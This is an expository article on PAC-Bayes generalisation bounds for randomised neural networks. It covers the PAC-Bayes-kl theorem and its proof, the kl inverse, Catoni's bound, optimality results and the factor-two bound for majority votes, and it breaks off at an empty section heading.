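# PAC-Bayes bounds for randomised neural networks and their majority votes

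## Randomised networks and three ways to predict with them

PAC-Bayes theory is a branch of statistical learning theory that deals with predictors whose parameters are random. It gives upper bounds on their error rates on new data. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning that the bound holds with high probability and up to a stated margin. "Bayes" refers to the two probability distributions in every such bound, the prior and the posterior, although the theory takes little more than these names from Bayesian statistics. For a neural network, the theory yields a certificate, a number that can be computed from the training data. *User-friendly Introduction to PAC-Bayes Bounds* (Alquier, 2021) gives the example of an error rate of at most 0.12 with probability at least 0.99.

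### Training error, true error and the cost of choosing

In binary classification, a learner receives a training sample S of n examples (x, y), where x is an input, such as an image, and y is its label, +1 or −1. The theory assumes that the examples are independent draws from a fixed distribution, which the learner does not know, and that future examples will come from the same distribution. A network with weights w maps each input to a label. The 0-1 loss is 1 if that label is wrong and 0 if it is right. The training error r(w) is the average loss over the sample, and the true error R(w) is the expected loss on a new example. The learner wants a low true error but can compute only the training error.

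For a single network that someone fixed before seeing the sample, the two are close. Its n losses behave like n flips of a coin with bias R(w), and a standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, gives with probability at least 1 − δ

R(w) ≤ r(w) + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ).

With 55,000 examples and δ = 0.01 the margin is about 0.0065.

Training invalidates this argument because the learner picks w using the same losses that the inequality treats as fresh random draws. Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, compares this to choosing an archer for a competition after one trial shot each. With enough poor archers, one will probably hit the bull's eye by luck and be chosen. The classical remedy is a bound that holds for every candidate w at once. With M candidates, the learner splits the permitted failure probability δ into M equal shares, which changes ln(1/δ)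 in the bound to ln(M/δ).

This remedy is useless for a large network. A network with 471,000 weights, each stored in 32 bits, gives 2 to the power of about 15 million candidates, so ln M is about 10.4 million. With 55,000 examples, the margin is 9.7. Since no error rate exceeds 1, the bound is vacuous.

More refined counts, usually the VC dimension, do no better. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that a class of predictors can label in every possible way. For neural networks it is typically at least as large as the number of weights, and bounds based on it fall below 1 only once there are about as many training examples as weights. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, considered MNIST, a collection of handwritten digit images with 55,000 training images of 784 pixels each. A first layer of only 72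 hidden units already makes the bound vacuous. The networks they trained had between 326,000 and 2.4 million weights, and the best known upper bounds on their VC dimension ranged from 26 million to 187 million. Yet these networks misclassified less than 2% of held-out images.

Counting also fails for a deeper reason. Dziugaite and Roy trained a network with 600 hidden units on randomly assigned labels. Its training error fell to 0.7%, but its test error was 50.8%, no better than guessing. A margin that depends only on the architecture and the number of examples, and that is valid for every data distribution, has to cover the gap between these two errors. It must therefore be at least about one half even when the labels are real, so a useful bound has to depend on what training did with the data.

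### Prior, posterior and the distance between them

PAC-Bayes bounds bring in this dependence by having the learner choose a distribution over weight vectors instead of a single weight vector. The learner starts from a prior distribution P, which it fixes without using the data on which the bound will be computed. For example, P can be a Gaussian centred at the random initial weights or at the weights of a network trained on a separate part of the data. After seeing the data, the learner chooses a second distribution, the posterior Q.

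The names "prior" and "posterior" can mislead. In Bayesian statistics the posterior follows from the prior and the data by Bayes' rule, whereas here Q may be any distribution. *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks* (Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues, 2020) therefore describes P as a reference distribution and Q as an unrestricted one. McAllester (2003) stresses in *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection* that the guarantee does not depend on the truth of the prior. A badly chosen prior makes the bound large, but the bound still holds.

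The complexity term of the bound is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two distributions, KL for short:

KL(Q‖P) = the average, over w drawn from Q, of ln( Q(w) / P(w) ).

KL(Q‖P) is zero if Q equals P and positive otherwise. If P spreads its mass evenly over M networks and Q spreads its mass evenly over K of them, then KL(Q‖P) = ln(M/K). If K = 1, the learner has picked a single network and the divergence is ln M, the same term as in the classical bound. If half of the M networks fit the data equally well and Q covers them all, the divergence is ln 2, about 0.69, however large M is. Seldin attributes this reduction to not selecting where the data give no reason to select. He likens the VC approach to a buffet where customers pay at the entrance whatever they eat, and PAC-Bayes to a restaurant where they pay on the way out for what they took.

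The theory began with the case where Q is P restricted to a subset of networks. *A PAC Analysis of a Bayesian Estimator* (Shawe-Taylor and Williamson, 1997) had already combined PAC guarantees with Bayesian methods, and *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems* (McAllester, 1998) bounded the error of a predictor drawn at random from such a restricted prior. *PAC-Bayesian Model Averaging* (McAllester, 1999) extended the theory to arbitrary Q.

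Neural networks have continuous weights, and the usual choice for both distributions is a Gaussian with independent coordinates. Let weight i have mean mᵢ and standard deviation τᵢ under P, and mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ under Q. The divergence is then a sum over the weights:

KL(Q‖P) = ½ Σᵢ [ (μᵢ − mᵢ)²/τᵢ² + σᵢ²/τᵢ² − 1 − ln(σᵢ²/τᵢ²) ].

The first term grows as the mean of a weight moves away from its prior mean, measured in prior standard deviations. The remaining terms depend on the change in width. Moving a mean by one prior standard deviation adds 0.5 to the KL divergence, and moving it by a tenth of a standard deviation adds 0.005. Narrowing a weight's distribution by 10% adds about 0.01, narrowing it to a tenth of the prior width adds 1.8, and narrowing it to a thousandth adds 6.4. The divergence goes to infinity as the width goes to zero, so a Gaussian prior gives no bound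 for a single network, which is a Q of zero width.

The key quantity in the theorem is roughly KL divided by n. If Q narrowed each of a million weights to a tenth of its prior width, the KL would be 1.8 million, far too large for a useful bound with 55,000 examples. A broad Q near P has a small KL because each weight contributes almost nothing. In Dziugaite and Roy's runs on real labels, the total KL was between about 5,100 and 8,600, or 0.004 to 0.018 per weight. The distributions of most weights therefore hardly differed from the prior.

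A broader Q tends to raise the training error because it adds more random noise to the weights. A low bound therefore needs a wide region of weight space in which most networks still classify the data well. Such regions are called flat minima. Dziugaite and Roy hypothesised that stochastic gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, finds good solutions only where they are surrounded by a large volume of nearly equally good ones. If so, a broad Q with low training error exists around the trained network, and the remaining task is to find it.

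### Three predictors from one distribution

Three rules are commonly used to label an input with a distribution Q over weights, and their errors can differ sharply even for the same Q.

The randomised network, or Gibbs classifier, draws new weights w from Q for every input and outputs the resulting network's label. Its true error rate, the Gibbs risk R(Q), is the average over Q of the individual networks' true error rates R(w). Its training error r(Q) is likewise the average over Q of their training errors r(w).

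The majority vote is deterministic. For each input, it outputs the label predicted by the largest share of networks, weighted by Q. If every network outputs plus or minus one, this label is the sign of the networks' expected output under Q. In practice, the vote usually runs over a finite number of sampled networks.

The mean-weight network is a single ordinary neural network whose weights are the mean of Q, which is the vector μ when Q is Gaussian. It takes the least computation of the three to run.

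Averaging the outputs of networks differs from averaging their errors. Suppose 70% of the mass of Q is on networks that label a given input correctly. The randomised network is wrong on that input with probability 0.3, and the vote is never wrong. If only 40% of the mass is on correct networks, the randomised network is wrong with probability 0.6 and the vote is always wrong. The vote can therefore do much better than the randomised network or somewhat worse, depending on how the errors of the individual networks overlap.

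PAC-Bayes theorems bound the Gibbs risk, so they apply directly to the randomised network. The majority vote's risk is at most twice the Gibbs risk, so twice the bound holds for the majority vote. The theorems do not bound the risk of the mean-weight network without a further argument.

A small example shows how complete this last gap is. Let a network have one input x, ten hidden weights and the output

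max(0, w₁x) + … + max(0, w₁₀x) − 0.01,

with a positive output meaning the label +1. Let x be 1 or −1 and let the correct label always be +1. Take P and Q to be the same distribution, ten independent Gaussians with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so that KL(Q‖P) = 0. A network drawn from Q errs on a given input only if none of its ten terms reaches 0.01, which happens about once in a thousand draws. The randomised network is thus almost always right, the vote is always right, and the bound on the Gibbs risk is as cheap as it can be. The mean-weight network has all ten weights equal to zero. Its output is −0.01 everywhere, and it is wrong on every input.

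Nobody would train such a network, and a trained Q is observed to concentrate around a mean that classifies well, but the theorem does not use this observation. Dziugaite and Roy left tighter control of the mean network's error to future work. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues measured all three predictors on test data and computed their certificates for the randomised one.

### What "with probability 1 − δ, for all Q at once" means

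All the bounds on the Gibbs risk in this family have the same form. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training sample, simultaneously for all posteriors Q, R(Q) is at most a quantity that depends on r(Q), KL(Q‖P), n and δ.

The probability is over the random draw of the sample. If many laboratories each drew a fresh sample of n examples and used the same prior, the bound would fail for some Q in at most a fraction δ of them on average. In the others, it would hold for every Q. A learner can therefore fit Q to the sample with any algorithm, compare a thousand candidates and keep the one with the lowest bound, without reducing the confidence. By contrast, Seldin warns that a test error stops being an unbiased estimate once someone has used it to choose between models.

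The freedom does not extend to P. If someone tunes the prior on the same sample, the guarantee no longer holds unless the bound includes a correction for the tuning. A laboratory also cannot tell from its own sample whether the inequality holds for it. The inequality is either true or false for that sample, and δ describes how often the procedure fails across samples.

The certificate applies only if new examples come from the same distribution as the training sample. If a network learned from one scanner's images and the hospital then replaces the scanner, the certificate no longer applies, even if the network still works. The Gibbs risk is also an average over inputs, so with a certificate of 0.1, all the errors could still fall on one rare kind of image.

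The Gibbs risk is also an average over networks, so one particular draw of weights can have a much higher error. For example, a posterior Q has a Gibbs risk of 0.1 if every network errs on a tenth of the inputs, but also if nine tenths of its mass lies on networks that make no errors and one tenth on networks that are always wrong. In the second case, someone who draws weights once and keeps them has a 10% chance of getting a network that is always wrong. Markov's inequality implies that, with a Gibbs risk of 0.1, at most a fifth of the mass of Q can lie on networks with an error of one half or more. It doesn't show whether a particular network is one of these, and Alquier gives a separate bound for a single draw.

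## The PAC-Bayes-kl theorem and the kl inverse

Most certificates for neural networks are derived from the PAC-Bayes-kl theorem. It bounds a divergence between the training error r(Q) and the Gibbs risk R(Q), and a short numerical calculation converts that bound into an upper bound on R(Q). John Langford and Matthias Seeger proved a first version in 2001. Maurer tightened it to the form now in use in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem* (2004).

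### The statement

The divergence is the binary kl, the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities q and p:

kl(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

The kl divergence is a natural measure here because it determines roughly how likely a given training error is for a given true error. Seldin shows that if a network's true error is p, the probability that its training error on n examples equals q is at most exp(−n·kl(q‖p)) and at least that value divided by n + 1. With 1,000 examples, the upper bound is 0.17 for a training error of 0.47 when the true error is 0.5, and about five in a million for a training error of 0.02 when the true error is 0.05. The gap is 0.03 in both cases, but it is much stronger evidence against the assumed true error when the errors are near zero.

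The theorem requires a prior P that does not depend on the sample, n independent examples and a loss between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, simultaneously for all posteriors Q,

kl( r(Q) ‖ R(Q) ) ≤ [ KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ) ] / n.

The right-hand side, c for short, limits how far R(Q) can lie above r(Q), because the divergence between them is at most c. Apart from KL(Q‖P) and the confidence level, c contains the term ln(2√n), which comes from the proof. The earlier version that Maurer improved had ln(2n) instead, and n − 1 in the denominator. Maurer calls the gain unspectacular, but it is larger when expressed as confidence. If the older version gives a bound with failure probability 1/100 at n = 10,000, the newer one gives the same bound with failure probability below 1/10,000.

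### The proof

The proof first separates the learner's choice of Q from the randomness of the sample. For any function f of the weights and any Q,

average over Q of f(w) ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln( average over P of exp(f(w)) ).

This is the change of measure, also called the Donsker-Varadhan inequality. We can derive it by weighting each w with P(w)/Q(w), which turns the average of exp( f(w) ) over P into the average of exp( f(w) − ln(Q(w)/P(w)) ) over Q. Because the exponential function is convex, this average is at least the exponential of the average exponent. The average exponent is the average of f over Q minus KL(Q‖P), so taking logarithms gives the inequality. Nothing in this argument is random, so the inequality holds for every Q, however the learner arrived at it.

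Now let f(w) be n·kl(r(w)‖R(w)), the scaled divergence between the training error and the true error of one network. The inequality becomes

n · average over Q of kl(r(w)‖R(w)) ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln M(S),

where M(S) is the average over P of exp( n·kl(r(w)‖R(w)) ). M(S) depends on the sample and on the prior, but not on Q. The rest of the proof has to control only this one number.

M(S) is non-negative, so by Markov's inequality it is at most its mean over samples divided by δ, with probability at least 1 − δ. The theorem's failure probability comes entirely from this step. On any sample where this bound on M(S) holds, the theorem's bound holds for every Q at once, so the learner may choose Q freely.

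M(S) is an average over P. Since P does not depend on the sample, we can swap this average with the one over samples when computing the mean of M(S). It is then enough to fix one network w and average exp( n·kl(r(w)‖R(w)) ) over samples.

For the 0-1 loss, the number of training errors k follows a binomial distribution with n trials and success probability R(w). The probability of k errors is the binomial coefficient "n choose k" times R(w)^k (1 − R(w))^(n−k). The exponential of n times the binary kl at k/n has exactly the same powers of R(w) and 1 − R(w) in its denominator, so the true error cancels. As *A unified recipe for deriving (time-uniform) PAC-Bayes bounds* (2023) shows line by line, what remains is

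ξ(n) = the sum, over k from 0 to n, of (n choose k) (k/n)^k (1 − k/n)^(n−k).

This sum is the same for every network whose true error lies strictly between 0 and 1. For n = 2 it is 1 + 0.5 + 1 = 2.5. Every term is a probability, so the sum is at most n + 1. Maurer used Stirling's approximation of factorials to show that it is at most about √(πn/2) + 2, which is below 2√n once n is at least 8. *Block-Sample MAC-Bayes Generalization Bounds* (2026) points out that smaller n can be checked by direct computation. For losses that can take values between 0 and 1, Maurer showed that replacing each loss by a coin flip with the same mean can only increase the average, so 2√n is still an upper bound.

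The mean of M(S) is therefore at most 2√n, and with probability at least 1 − δ

average over Q of kl(r(w)‖R(w)) ≤ [ KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ) ] / n.

This inequality averages the divergences of individual networks, while the theorem compares the average errors r(Q) and R(Q). The binary kl is jointly convex in its two arguments, so the divergence between the averages is at most the average of the divergences, which completes the proof.

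The step that exchanges the two averages fails if P depends on the sample. Suppose the labels are fair coin flips and a network has memorised the sample, much as Dziugaite and Roy's network did with random labels. Its training error is 0, its true error is 1/2, and kl(0‖1/2) = ln 2. Putting all of P's mass on this network after seeing the data would make M(S) equal to 2ⁿ instead of something near 2√n. With Q = P, KL(Q‖P) would be zero, and for n = 55,000 and δ = 0.05 the theorem would limit the divergence to 0.00017, although the actual divergence is 0.69 on every sample.

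Maurer identifies Markov's inequality as the loosest step and shows that the others are nearly tight. The change of measure is an equality for the posterior that weights each network in proportion to P(w) times exp( n·kl(r(w)‖R(w)) ). This posterior gives extra weight to networks whose training errors differ most from their true errors. No learner could construct it, since it requires the true errors, but the theorem has to cover it. Since ξ(n) is at least √n for n ≥ 2, a finer estimate of the sum could not remove the logarithmic term.

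### From the divergence to a number

The theorem leaves R(Q) inside the binary kl. The kl inverse extracts it:

kl⁻¹(q, c) = the largest p between 0 and 1 for which kl(q‖p) ≤ c.

If c denotes the theorem's budget, the certificate is R(Q) ≤ kl⁻¹(r(Q), c). The inverse has no simple formula, but it is easy to compute because kl(q‖p) increases continuously from zero to infinity as p goes from q towards 1, so it equals c at exactly one value of p.

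Bisection starts with the interval from q to 1 and evaluates the kl at the midpoint. If the value is above c, the midpoint becomes the new upper end; otherwise, it becomes the new lower end. After twenty halvings, the interval is less than a millionth wide. Reporting the upper end keeps the certificate valid despite the rounding.

Newton's method is faster. The derivative of kl(q‖p) with respect to p is (p − q)/(p(1 − p)), so each step replaces p by

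p − ( kl(q‖p) − c ) · p(1 − p)/(p − q).

The curve is convex, so its tangents lie below it. If the method starts above the solution, every later point is therefore at or above the solution, and the method can stop after any step and still return a valid upper bound. A safe starting point is q + √(c/2), if this is below 1.

For example, suppose n = 55,000, δ = 0.05, the training error is 0.03 and the KL divergence is 5,000, slightly less than in Dziugaite and Roy's runs. The logarithmic term is 9.1, so c = 5,009.1/55,000 = 0.0911, and the KL divergence accounts for 99.8% of it. Newton's method starts at 0.2434, moves to 0.1682 and then to 0.1618, after which the first four decimals no longer change. The Gibbs risk is therefore at most 16.2% with probability at least 95%.

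r(Q) is an average over infinitely many networks. Unless a formula for it exists, researchers estimate it by sampling networks from Q and use a second kl inverse to account for the sampling error. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) takes a nested formula of this kind from Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues.

### Why a low training error helps so much

If the training error is zero, the inverse has a closed form. The first term of kl(0‖p) vanishes and the second is −ln(1 − p), so

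kl⁻¹(0, c) = 1 − exp(−c).

For c = 0.01 this is 0.00995, almost exactly c. With 55,000 examples and δ = 0.05, this value of c corresponds to a KL divergence of about 541.

The older way to obtain an explicit bound uses Pinsker's inequality, kl(q‖p) ≥ 2(p − q)². Solving for p gives

R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + √(c/2),

which is McAllester's form of the bound with better constants. For zero training error and c = 0.01 its value is 0.0707, seven times the exact inverse. The ratio grows as c shrinks, because one bound is proportional to √c and the other to c. If the KL stays the same and the small logarithmic term is ignored, halving the certificate takes four times as many examples under Pinsker's inequality and only twice as many under the exact inverse.

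The difference comes from the variance of a coin flip, which is p(1 − p). For q close to p, the binary kl is approximately (p − q)²/(2p(1 − p)), the squared gap divided by twice the variance. Pinsker's inequality in effect replaces the variance with its largest possible value, 1/4. This approximation is accurate near p = 1/2, but at p = 0.01 the variance is only 0.0099, about 25 times smaller. The training error of a network that is rarely wrong fluctuates little, so a low observed error gives a more precise estimate of the true error.

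The same approximation explains the change of rate. It gives a gap of about √(2p(1 − p)c). While p is well away from zero, the factor p(1 − p) hardly changes with c and the gap shrinks like √c. If the training error is zero, the gap is p itself. The equation then reads p² ≈ 2pc, so p is proportional to c. (The approximation is too crude at this distance to give the right constant, which is 1 and not 2.)

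Closed forms that follow both regimes start from a refined version of Pinsker's inequality, kl(q‖p) ≥ (p − q)²/(2p) for p above q. It is stronger than Pinsker's whenever p is below 1/4. One consequence, which Seldin uses to explain the fast rate, is

p ≤ q + √(2qc) + 2c.

The square root term is larger than the linear term only when q is greater than 2c. García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025), in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, proved that the last term can be c instead of 2c. For c = 0.01, the bounds compare as follows.

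| Training error | Exact kl inverse | García-Pérez and colleagues | Pinsker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0707 |
| 0.01 | 0.0311 | 0.0341 | 0.0807 |
| 0.10 | 0.1477 | 0.1547 | 0.1707 |
| 0.30 | 0.3672 | 0.3875 | 0.3707 |

Pinsker's inequality gives a loose bound at low training errors, but at 0.30 it is nearly exact and tighter than the newer formula. García-Pérez and colleagues mapped which closed form is tightest for each combination of training error and budget, and Pinsker's is tightest over the largest area. None of the closed forms is tighter than the exact inverse, so there is no reason to use them for a final certificate. They are useful mainly as training objectives because they are easy to differentiate.

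### Catoni's bound as the same bound

Olivier Catoni published a bound in 2007 that looks quite different. It has a constant β > 0, which the learner must fix before seeing the sample. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all Q,

R(Q) ≤ [ 1 − exp( −β r(Q) − (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/n ) ] / (1 − exp(−β)).

The term ln(2√n) is absent. Otherwise the proof is the one above, with the binary kl replaced by the function

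D_β(q, p) = −ln( 1 − p + p·exp(−β) ) − βq.

For a fixed network and the 0-1 loss, the average over samples of exp( n·D_β(r(w), R(w)) ) is exactly 1. The error count k = n·r(w) is binomial, so the average of exp(−βk) is (1 − R(w) + R(w)·exp(−β))^n, which the first term of D_β cancels. Since ln 1 = 0, this step adds nothing to the bound.

The link to the kl inverse appears when β varies. Fix q and p with p > q > 0. Setting the derivative of D_β with respect to β to zero gives

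exp(β) = p(1 − q) / ( q(1 − p) ).

At this β, the expression 1 − p + p·exp(−β) simplifies to (1 − p)/(1 − q), and D_β(q, p) becomes exactly kl(q‖p). The binary kl is therefore the largest of Catoni's functions at each pair of errors. A value of p above q satisfies kl(q‖p) ≤ c if and only if it satisfies D_β(q, p) ≤ c for every β. The largest p that passes all these tests is the smallest of the limits that the individual tests set. In symbols,

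kl⁻¹(q, c) = the minimum over β > 0 of [ 1 − exp(−βq − c) ] / (1 − exp(−β)).

If q = 0, the expression decreases towards 1 − exp(−c) as β → ∞, which agrees with the earlier formula. Letarte, Germain and colleagues (2019) state this identity as a theorem for their networks in *Dichotomize and Generalize*, with c equal to the PAC-Bayes-kl budget. They could therefore train by gradient descent on an explicit formula, adjusting β together with the weights, and obtain the value the kl inverse would give.

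In the example with a training error of 0.03 and c = 0.0911, the formula gives 0.180 for β = 1 and 0.174 for β = 3. Its minimum value is 0.1618, at β ≈ 1.83, which matches the result from Newton's method.

The identity holds for equal budgets, but the two theorems have different ones. Catoni's has ln(1/δ) and is valid for one β chosen in advance. The best β depends on the data through r(Q), so minimising over β with Catoni's smaller budget does not give a valid bound. The PAC-Bayes-kl theorem permits the minimisation because its budget also includes ln(2√n). *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) derives from the kl theorem a version of Catoni's bound that holds for all values of the constant at once, with an extra term of ln ξ(n). For 55,000 examples, ln(2√n) is 6.15, which adds 0.0001 to c. The penalty for a poor guess of β in the example above is a hundred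 times as large.

### How near the theorem is to optimal

Since Catoni's function can take the place of the binary kl in the proof, other functions might do better than either. Any convex function of the two errors will serve. The proof then yields a bound whose logarithmic term depends on the average exponential of that function, in the way that ln(2√n) depends on ξ(n). Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021), in *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, asked which convex function gives the smallest bound. They proved that, for given values of r(Q) and KL(Q‖P), none can go below

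kl⁻¹( r(Q), [ KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) ] / n ).

This is the PAC-Bayes-kl bound without ln(2√n). The theorem is optimal among bounds with this type of proof, except possibly for the logarithmic term. Langford conjectured in 2002 that the term can be removed, and Foong and colleagues left the question open. The value without the term is a limit on what this type of proof can achieve, and nobody has shown that it is a valid bound.

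The term has almost no effect on the certificate for a network trained on MNIST. In the running example, dropping it would lower the certificate from 0.1618 to 0.1617. It matters when data are scarce. With 30 examples, no training errors, a KL of 1 and δ = 0.1, the certificate is 0.173 with the term and would be 0.104 without it.

Foong and colleagues also ran experiments on generated one-dimensional classification tasks with as few as 30 examples. They trained neural networks to produce priors and posteriors that made each kind of bound as small as possible on average. In one variant, they also trained a neural network to serve as the convex function in the bound. The resulting bound was no better than a Catoni bound with a well-chosen constant, and both nearly reached the conjectured limit.

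PAC-Bayes bounds compared less favourably with test-set bounds, which evaluate one fixed predictor on examples not used in training. The simplest test-set bound, the Chernoff bound, is kl(r‖R) ≤ ln(1/δ)/n, where r is the error on n test examples. The best PAC-Bayes bounds were slightly tighter than this. The sharpest test-set bound uses exact binomial probabilities, and with 60% of the data held out it was tighter than all the PAC-Bayes bounds. However, its predictor learned from only 40% of the data, so it had roughly twice the true error of the PAC-Bayes predictor that used the same split. Foong and colleagues also show that no convex function can make the PAC-Bayes bound reduce to the exact binomial one when Q = P, so closing this gap requires a different proof.

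Hellström and Guedj (2023), in *Comparing Comparators in Generalization Bounds*, explain why the binary kl works best. Each assumption about the loss has a worst-case distribution, and the best function describes how fast the probabilities of large deviations fall for averages under that distribution. For losses between 0 and 1, the worst case is a Bernoulli distribution and the function is the binary kl. For losses with Gaussian tails, the function is the squared difference divided by twice the variance. The logarithmic term disappears if the bound only needs to hold on average over samples. For guarantees that hold with high probability, they give an alternative term that depends on the smaller of KL(Q‖P) and the number of training errors. With no training errors, this term is ln(π²/3), about 1.19, whatever the sample size. In the example with 30 data points, it lowers the certificate from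 0.173 to 0.139.

Guan, Farokhi and Zhu (2025), in *A DPI-PAC-Bayesian Framework for Generalization Bounds*, remove the logarithmic term completely, but only for single predictors from a finite class with a uniform prior. Their result then coincides with the classical bound for finite classes, which never had the term. It does not carry over to a randomised network, whose low KL depends on a broad Q over continuous weights. Seldin explains that the classical argument does not transfer because the change of measure needs an exponential average, which is at least √n. For one fixed predictor, the probability of a large deviation can be calculated directly, without that average.

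Other work changes the complexity term. *Better-than-KL PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2024) proves that the KL divergence is not the best possible measure of the distance between Q and P, and replaces it with one that gives a bound of order √(KL × TV/n), apart from a logarithmic term. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that Q and P assign to any event. It is at most 1, and the gain is large when it is small but KL is large, as can happen when Q is formed by moving a little of P's mass a long way. The gain vanishes for Gaussian distributions over a large network's weights, because if their KL is in the thousands, they barely overlap and TV is practically 1. *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds* (2026) uses another family of divergences for losses with Gaussian tails.

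PAC-Bayes bounds can also be tightened by using the variance of the loss. *Tighter PAC-Bayes Bounds Through Coin-Betting* (2023) replaces the binary kl with the logarithm of a gambler's wealth in a game of bets on whether each loss will be above or below its mean. The game is fair, so the wealth is unlikely to become large, which limits the gap between the training loss and the true loss. Relaxing the main result gives bounds that shrink with the observed variance and can be tighter than the kl bound for losses with intermediate values. In Seldin's extreme case, the loss always equals 1/2 and so has no variance, but the kl bound is the same as for a fair coin. Using the variance doesn't give this advantage for the 0-1 loss, because its mean determines its variance and the binary kl already takes this into account. The 2004 form therefore remains the usual starting point for error rates. *Dimension-Free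 PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026), for example, begins from the same inequality with the same ln(2√n/δ).

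## From the randomised network to the majority vote

The randomised network can label the same input differently on different occasions. Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote* that this is unacceptable in medical diagnosis, for example. The majority vote over Q avoids this inconsistency, but its certificate includes the factor of two.

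### The factor of two

For an example (x, y), let e(x, y) be the share of Q's mass on networks that label x wrongly. The average of e over new examples is the Gibbs risk R(Q).

With two labels, the vote errs on an example only if at least half the mass of Q is on networks that err there, so only if e(x, y) ≥ 1/2. (If the mass is split exactly in half, the argument counts the tie as an error.) Markov's inequality then gives

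risk of the vote ≤ probability that e(x, y) ≥ 1/2 ≤ 2 · average of e(x, y) = 2R(Q).

The second step holds because 2e is never negative and is at least 1 on every example where e ≥ 1/2, so its average is at least the fraction of such examples. Langford and Shawe-Taylor (2002) already called the result a folk theorem in *PAC-Bayes & Margins*.

The bound still holds with more than two classes, even though the winning label's share of the mass can be well below one half. If more than half the mass is on the correct label, no other label can have a larger share, so the vote is right. Therefore, whenever the vote is wrong, at least half the mass is on wrong labels. *Second Order PAC-Bayesian Bounds for the Weighted Majority Vote* (Masegosa, Lorenzen and colleagues, 2020) states the theorem in this general form. With three or more classes, the vote can also be right when most of the mass is on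 wrong labels, which makes the bound looser than in the two-class case. For example, if the correct label has 40% of the mass and the other two have 35% and 25%, the vote is right although 60% of the mass is on wrong labels.

If the PAC-Bayes-kl theorem gives R(Q) ≤ B, the risk of the vote is at most 2B. The doubling argument does not depend on the sample, so this bound holds with the same confidence as the bound on R(Q). In the previous section's running example, with a training error of 0.03 and a KL of 5,000, the randomised network had a certificate of 16.2%, so the vote has one of 32.4%.

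This calculation uses the average training error of the networks, not the training error of their vote. If the networks have an average training error of 0.3, the vote's certificate is above 0.6 even when the vote labels every training example correctly, because the kl inverse gives a value above 0.3, which is then doubled.

### How far apart the two risks can be

Suppose 51% of the networks are wrong on a particular tenth of the inputs, and no network errs anywhere else. The Gibbs risk is then 5.1%, while the risk of the majority vote is 10%, almost twice as high. As the share of wrong networks falls from 51% towards one half, the ratio of the two risks approaches two, so the factor of two cannot be improved in general.

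If 40% of the networks are wrong on each input, but a different set fails from one input to the next, the Gibbs risk is 40% and the majority vote is never wrong. The bound of twice the Gibbs risk is then 80%, which is useless. *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote* (Germain, Lacasse and colleagues, 2015) describes the limiting case, in which slightly less than half the mass errs on each example. The randomised network is then hardly better than a coin flip and the vote is perfect, while the bound is close to 1.

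With two labels, the factor-two argument also gives a lower bound. When applied to correct answers, it shows that the vote is right at most twice as often as the randomised network, so the vote's risk is at least 2R(Q) − 1. This bound is negative, and so uninformative, when the Gibbs risk is below one half. For example, a Gibbs risk of 0.1 is compatible with any vote risk from 0 to 0.2.

An exact formula shows where in this range the vote falls. Leblanc and Germain (2025), in *A Framework for PAC-Bayes Derandomization*, split the examples into those on which the vote errs and those on which it is right. Let a be the average share of Q's mass that errs on the first group, and b the average share that errs on the second. The Gibbs risk is then a times the risk of the vote plus b times the rest, and solving for the risk of the vote gives

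risk of the vote = (R(Q) − b) / (a − b).

Since a is at least 1/2 and b is at least 0, the vote's risk is at most 2R(Q). It comes near this limit only if little more than half of the mass errs where the vote errs and almost none errs where the vote is correct. In the first example above, a is 0.51 and b is 0. If all networks give identical answers, a is 1 and b is 0, and the two risks are equal. More generally, if a share of at least 1/(1 + ε) of the mass errs wherever the vote errs, the factor falls from 2 to 1 + ε. The vote beats the randomised network when many of the networks' errors fall on examples that the majority gets right, which makes b large. Masegosa and colleagues report that this is usual in practice.

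A learner cannot simply put the training-data values of a and b into the formula. Leblanc and Germain prove a version of the PAC-Bayes-kl theorem for each of the two groups, but it requires a classifier chosen before seeing the sample, and the vote depends on the sample through Q. The theorem also divides the KL by the number of examples in the group. A good classifier makes few training errors, so the group used to bound a would be small and the bound very loose.

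For a vote over a finite list of classifiers, however, the weights alone give a lower limit on a. Wherever the vote errs, the weights of the wrong classifiers add up to at least one half, so the smallest sum of weights that reaches one half can replace 1/2 in the argument. For an odd number T of classifiers with equal weights, this sum is (T + 1)/(2T) and the factor becomes 2T/(T + 1), which is 1.5 for three classifiers, 1.67 for five and 1.98 for 101. Unequal weights can lower the factor further. With weights of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 it is 1.11, but that vote always matches the first classifier's prediction.

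In Leblanc and Germain's experiments, the doubling made the certificate loose, but avoiding it could raise the test error. On Adult, a dataset for predicting people's income from census data, the factor-two certificate was 46.9% and the vote's test error was 22.2%. Half the certificate is about 23.5%, so almost all of the gap came from the doubling rather than from the PAC-Bayes theorem. After they adjusted the weights to raise the limit on a, the certificate fell to 23.2% and the test error was 21.7%. On the CODRNA dataset, the same method lowered the certificate from 40.2% to 24.7%, but the test error rose from 12.0% to 23.6%.

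The factor-two bound also works poorly for choosing the weights of a vote. The Gibbs risk is an average of individual error rates, so moving weight to the best network always lowers it, even if the other networks were correcting its mistakes in the vote. Masegosa and colleagues found that minimising the bound concentrated the weight on a few classifiers and typically raised the test error of the vote. Bounds that account for how often two networks err together avoid this problem.

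### Averaging outputs instead of counting labels

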